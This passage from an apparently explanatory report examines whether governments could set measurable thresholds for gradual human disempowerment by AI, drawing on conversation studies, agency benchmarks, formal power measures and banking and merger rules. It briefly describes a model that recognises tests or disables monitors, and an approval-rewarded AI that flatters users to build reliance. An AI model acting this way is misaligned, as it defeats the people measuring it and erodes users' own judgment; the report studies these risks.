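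There is near-universal agreement only on the extreme cases, and a government that waited for them might be too late to respond.

### Measurers who lose influence themselves

A national statistics office needs money and data from the government, and it needs ministers to act on its findings. A government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to fund unwelcome findings about them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may undermine the usual ways societies correct their mistakes. Better measurement would not solve this problem, because people would no longer be able to act on the results.

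*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that people may not notice subtle losses of control until they have already given up their authority. But it suggests that forecasting methods or long-term studies might detect disempowerment before the worst effects occur.

Whether they could do so in time depends on how early the threshold is. In the example of the ten releases, suppose that institutions need the time of three releases to respond, and that they lose the power to respond after the eighth, so they must start by the fifth. A threshold at a total cut of one quarter would be early enough, because the human share crosses it after the fourth release, but the share doesn't fall below half of all decisions until the eighth, so a threshold there would be too late. Real regulators would not know where the point of no return was, so they would have to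 set the threshold early and accept false alarms.

Publishing the measurements might slow the loss or speed it up. Jedlička borrows the idea of performativity from economics, where it means that indices and models can help create the reality they describe. Reports of a decline in citizens' influence might lead voters to organize while employers and governments still need them, or might convince people that resistance is pointless.

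This obstacle hardly applies to weapons, because a terrorist's progress with a pathogen does not weaken the laboratory that tests the model. It applies more to loss of control, because a model that can recognize a test or disable a monitor also undermines the people measuring it.

### Which thresholds remain possible

The table shows how each obstacle affects thresholds on a single model, system-level thresholds and the thresholds that companies already use for misuse.

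| Obstacle | Threshold on one model | System-level threshold | Misuse thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm depends on adoption and institutions | Ruled out, except as a first filter | Possible | Affected, but a worst-case user largely solves it |
| Small losses add up | Ruled out if the baseline is the previous model | Possible with a fixed baseline | Equally affected |
| No single responsible actor | Ruled out as the main safeguard | Possible if governments can act | Affected when attackers combine models |
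| No outside reference point | Ruled out if it requires a score for how well society serves people | Possible for specific powers, not for overall satisfaction | Hardly affected |
| No comparison society | Ruled out if it requires proof that the model caused the loss | Possible without proof of cause | Hardly affected, because trials have control groups |
| Disagreement over empowerment | Possible, but a company has little authority to choose | Possible through a political decision | Less affected, because few people dispute that mass death is bad |
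| Measurers lose influence | Possible only while someone can enforce it | Possible only if set early | Hardly affected |

No single obstacle rules out every threshold, but two together might. A democratic government needs broad agreement on what counts as disempowerment before it can justify action that requires sacrifice, and it needs to act while its institutions still work. If agreement came only after those institutions had lost their power, no threshold would be both legitimate and early enough. System-level thresholds would then fail as completely as thresholds on a single model, which fail because societies vary. But whether agreement would come too late depends on how fast people lose influence and how soon they notice, which are empirical questions.

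## The case that the obstacle is current practice

Most attempts to measure disempowerment date from 2025 and 2026, and several are proposals that nobody has carried out yet. The missing threshold may therefore reflect a lack of effort more than the nature of the risk. The best evidence for this view is the progress a few small teams have made, and the fact that bank and competition regulators already base rules on the measured state of a market.

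### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's model Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

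The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of distorted action, for example, the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human rater's, a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

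The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs that it had distorted their actions appeared in 0.018%, as when a user sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

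A developer could set a threshold on such a rate today, but it would also need to track the total number of severe cases. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% means about 76,000 severe cases a day. If the developer halved the rate while use quadrupled, the total would rise to about 152,000.

The rate also depends on who uses the model. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, in the users, or only in the kind of user who leaves a rating. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is direct evidence that satisfaction is a poor guide to empowerment.

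The study leaves out most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. But AI may replace the most people in technical work. By the study's definition, a manager who uses Claude to automate a department is not disempowered if he understands the consequences and wants them, and the clerks who lose their jobs are not counted because they took no part in the conversation. The researchers chose this limit deliberately because they had only single transcripts. They assessed how well people understand and act within their situation, not how much power the situation gives them.

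### A test of how models treat users

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is a test that developers can run before release. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment, and it tests six model behaviors that should support it. For each behavior, a model answers 500 simulated requests, and a second model scores each answer by deducting points from ten. For example, if a student asks for guidance without being told the solution, a model that gives the solution loses seven points.

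| Behavior | What earns a high score | Average over 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's odd priority, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
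| Encourage learning | Helping the user to work out the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

More capable models did not consistently do better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Developers can evidently build models that maintain these boundaries, which weakens the argument that disempowerment is beyond their control, at least for their own users.

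People disagree considerably about which answers support agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, the agreement between a typical rater and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The marking model's agreement was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from trying to maximize the score, partly because the definition of agency is so contested. They tested only single messages in English.

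Even a perfect score would reveal little about a model's effect on society. A model that asks good clarifying questions supports its user's agency, but it may also replace an office clerk more easily than a model that guesses.

### Formal measures of power

Mathematical definitions could in principle apply to any person and any situation. Empowerment, for example, measures how much a person's actions can determine future states. It is the maximum information that the choice of an action *A* can carry about the resulting state *S*, or max *I*(*A*; *S*) over all ways of choosing *A*. POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how well a person could do on average across many possible goals if they acted optimally for each one.

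Suppose a person must choose one of four doors, each leading to a different room where they will then stay. They can reach four outcomes, so their empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. We can calculate POWER without knowing which room they would like by giving each room a random value between 0 and 1 and assuming that they pick the best. The expected value of the best of *n* rooms is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.80 for four.

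| Situation | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Four doors to four rooms | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Two doors locked | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Three doors locked | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Three doors locked, and the last room is sure to be pleasant (value between 0.9 and 1) | 0 bits | 0.95 |

The person in the last row has no choice, yet has the highest POWER. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) criticizes POWER for counting good luck as control. This is a serious defect for studying gradual disempowerment, since citizens who live comfortably under a government that doesn't need them are in much the same position as the person in the pleasant room. POWER also depends on which goals the mathematician assumes people might have.

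Empowerment is zero in that room, as it should be. But it doesn't depend on what the person wants, so a loss of empowerment doesn't show how much worse off they are by their own standards. It also doesn't depend on what they know. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Similarly, the four doors would still give 2 bits of empowerment if none of them had a label.

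Oberman also considers ranking people by the whole set of futures they can bring about. This requires no assumption about goals, but it leaves many pairs of people unranked. For example, it can't rank a rich person who cannot leave the house against a poor person who can travel, because each has options the other lacks. The ranking also doesn't provide the number required to set a threshold.

Oberman measures the value that a person can still guarantee, by their original standards, whatever an AI adviser tells them. Suppose someone prefers a demanding task to an easy one and, left alone, would always choose it, for a value of 1 per round. If they follow the AI's advice 19% of the time, an AI that recommends the easy task can reduce that value to 0.81. If the AI recommends the demanding task, the person receives the full 1 but can still guarantee only 0.81, because the advice might change.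 Kulveit and colleagues need this distinction between what people receive and what they can guarantee themselves.

In the model, reliance on the AI also grows with use. If *ε* is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice, its next value is (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*), where *η* is how strongly a message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. With *η* = 0.1 and no fading, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10 after one round and 0.19 after two.

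An AI that developers reward for users' approval may have a reason to build this reliance. A slightly less helpful but more flattering message gets less approval now, but users who come to rely on the AI approve more readily later. In one numerical example, the AI's best strategy includes building reliance if sessions last 16 rounds, but not if they last 15. The same model would therefore be harmless in a product with short sessions but not in one with longer sessions. A one-time test before release can't show that the model will be harmless in every product, though limiting how long it remembers a user might keep it harmless. In this example, the obstacle is what companies currently test, which a regulator could address.

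The measure does not extend easily to a whole society. Oberman describes the guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic" and points out that the people who would enforce a limit on AI's influence are themselves AI users. The calculation also assumes that people's unaided abilities never decline, although disuse may erode them. Simply adding up the guarantees of millions of people would not work either, because some kinds of influence are relative. For example, when one voter gains influence over an election, other voters lose some.

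### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the economy, culture and the state. Economic indicators include AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI and how many people have close relationships with AI. Political indicators include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation, since people lose some control over laws they can't understand without AI.

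Many of these measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such figures don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If programmers let AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they could never have built themselves. The post recommends adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned or tests of whether they can still predict what a system will do.

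Labor's share of national income avoids this problem because it measures what people earn, not what tools they use, but it is hard to interpret. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, while Kulveit and colleagues write that labor's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since the lower figure covers only employees, while broader measures also count part of what self-employed people earn. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that labor's share has fallen.

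A real fall in a consistent series could still have several causes. For example, heavy investment in data centers can raise profits and lower labor's share before AI has replaced anyone. Labor's share could also stay the same while most people lost influence. If wages remained at half of national income but a tenth as many people earned them, most people could no longer exert pressure by going on strike. Consumer spending would help as a second indicator. In the US, it has been fairly stable at around 70% of output. If it held up while labor's share collapsed, people would be living on investments or government payments and would depend on whoever controlled them.

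Combining indicators into an index is the usual way to handle something this complicated. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index that would track how power is shifting among AI companies, governments, the public and other groups. It would cover the sources of each group's power, the means of using it, and its scope and degree. So far they have completed the theoretical framework, which is the first of ten steps the OECD recommends for building an index. They suggest choosing the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews with experts and affected groups.

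The proposal concerns the power some groups of people have over others, and Kim and colleagues explicitly exclude the power of algorithms themselves. If every group handed decisions to AI at the same pace, the disparities between groups might stay the same while people as a whole lost influence. The index is therefore better suited to detecting a concentration of power in a few companies than the broader loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

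Researchers who measure democracy have got much further. The *GSoD Indices Technical Procedures Guide* (2026), from the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, describes data on many attributes of democracy in countries around the world from 1975 to 2025. These data would provide the fixed baseline that a threshold needs. International IDEA does not combine the attributes into a single score for democracy, so a rule would have to refer to particular ones.

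*AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, another online post, argues that indices like these suit a world before AI because they record damage only after it has happened. Its authors are building an index of how exposed each democracy is, using 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 others. They favor small, early triggers because this kind of backsliding may be harder to reverse than earlier kinds.

A cut-off on an index is usually somewhat arbitrary, but some settings have a natural one. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many members of "decisive coalitions" are human. Such a coalition is, roughly, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. If AI systems replace the members of a five-person committee one at a time, each replacement reduces the human share by 20 percentage points, but under majority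 rule the AI systems can't decide without a human vote until the third replacement. The count can mislead, however, if the human members approve whatever the AI recommends.

Economic theory provides another possible cut-off. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions require both shared general knowledge and knowledge of a person's own circumstances. People add to the shared knowledge when they make the effort to learn, and AI that gives good personal advice gives them less reason to do so. According to the MIT Stone Center, modestly accurate AI can make people better off overall in this model, while very accurate AI can do more harm than good. The amount of shared knowledge also has a critical level that acts as a tipping point. A government that could estimate this level would have a reason to act before the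 community reached it, but a community's general knowledge is much harder to measure than its income.

### Rules for large banks and mergers

Financial regulators already use a threshold for a risk that depends on the connections between institutions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, designed a score for how much damage a large bank's failure would do to the financial system. The score covers the bank's size, its links to other institutions, its complexity, its business across borders, and how hard it would be to replace.

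For each of these, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for a group of the world's largest banks. The bank's score is its average share in hundredths of a percentage point, so an average share of 2% gives a score of 200. Any bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital to absorb losses. For a score from 130 to 229, the extra capital must equal 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and higher bands require more.

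This rule is far from perfect. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed changes to stop banks from lowering their scores by shrinking their balance sheets around reporting dates. Because each score is a share, it stays the same if every bank doubles in size, even though the system may have become more dangerous. The committee based the original cut-off partly on where banks' scores clustered, and it let supervisors use their own judgment to add banks. Regulators still adopted the rule without waiting for a precise theory of financial crises.

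Competition authorities use a simpler number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which Kim and colleagues cite as an example of an influential index. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Suppose five companies supply a government with AI, with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The index is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

If the two smallest companies merge, their combined share is 25%. Their part of the sum rises from 225 + 100 = 325 to 25² = 625, so the index rises by 300 to 2,550. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. This merger meets both conditions. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, and the authorities have to persuade a court to block the deal.

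The index would be the same whether the government used AI for 5% of its decisions or 95%. It can show that a few suppliers dominate the market, but not that officials have stopped making decisions, so applying it to AI companies is not enough to measure disempowerment.

The more useful lesson is that both rules make particular firms responsible for part of a danger that depends on the whole market. The calculation uses a bank's share of the total or the increase that a merger causes, so each firm has a definite duty. Regulators can also act at a convenient time, either before a merger or when they set a bank's capital requirement for the coming year.

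### What a rule for disempowerment would need

These rules are usable because regulators agree on an indicator and set a cut-off in advance, someone has to respond when the indicator crosses the cut-off, and an authority can compel them if they don't.

| Requirement | Large banks | Mergers | Disempowerment across society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed indicator | Average share across five categories | Sum of squared market shares | None agreed; many candidates |
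| Cut-off | Score of 130 | Index above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100 | None |
| Responsible party | The bank | The merging companies | Unclear |
| Authority that can act | Bank supervisors | Competition authorities and courts | Parts exist, in labor, tax and election law |

A government could meet all four requirements now within a single institution, such as an agency where AI recommends whether to grant welfare benefits and officials approve or reject each recommendation. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending such officials examples they ought to flag, to find out whether they are merely rubber-stamping.

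Suppose auditors slip 200 wrong recommendations into the officials' work each year. The officials catch 180 in the first year but only 120 three years later, so the catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. If the legislature had set a minimum of 75%, the agency would clearly be below it, since the margin of error on the later figure is about seven percentage points. The law could then require the agency to train or hire officials, or to give the AI fewer cases, until the rate recovered.

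This rule measures whether people are still in control, not just how much AI they use, but it has gaps. A commenter on the post warns that such tests focus on errors that are easy to define. They can also miss institutional failures, such as an agency that learns of a mistake but does nothing because it fears liability. The agency could pass the test every year while ordinary citizens lost all say in the rules for benefits.

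Extending the approach to a whole society is much harder. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but the number doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A low value also describes only the present, whereas disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost any realistic means of recovery. A rule would therefore need two measures, one of how much influence people have and one of whether they could regain it.

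Moon and Boudreaux want organizations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. An agency could test this by switching off its AI for a week and counting how many cases its staff completed correctly. A country can't do the same with its economy, but it could require such exercises in tax offices, courts and power companies.

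The indicator would also have to withstand political pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty told a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Rival governments could accept the result because experts on both sides could check it. An estimate of citizens' influence is much easier to dispute, and the government that publishes it may have the most to gain from a favorable result. That is a reason to prefer narrow indicators that outsiders can verify, such as the catch rate, and to give the work to auditors whom ministers can't easily dismiss.

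Responsibility is probably the largest gap. A legislature could borrow from the banking rule and give each AI supplier a score based on its share of the work that AI does in essential institutions. Suppliers above a cut-off might have to pay for audits or help customers keep trained staff. But a score based on shares would stay constant as AI took over more of the institutions' work, so the law would also need to limit the total amount of work AI does. The government would have to answer for that limit, because no supplier could bring the total down alone.

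AI companies have already accepted roughly this kind of threshold for one social process, the speed of AI research, despite serious doubts about how to measure it. The research happens largely inside the company that set the threshold, so the company can monitor its speed and respond. For disempowerment, a legislature would have to name who must monitor it and who must respond.

Some measurements can't wait for that decision. Auditors who want to know how well officials overruled AI in 2026 have to test those officials before their habits and skills change, because nobody can reconstruct the results afterwards.
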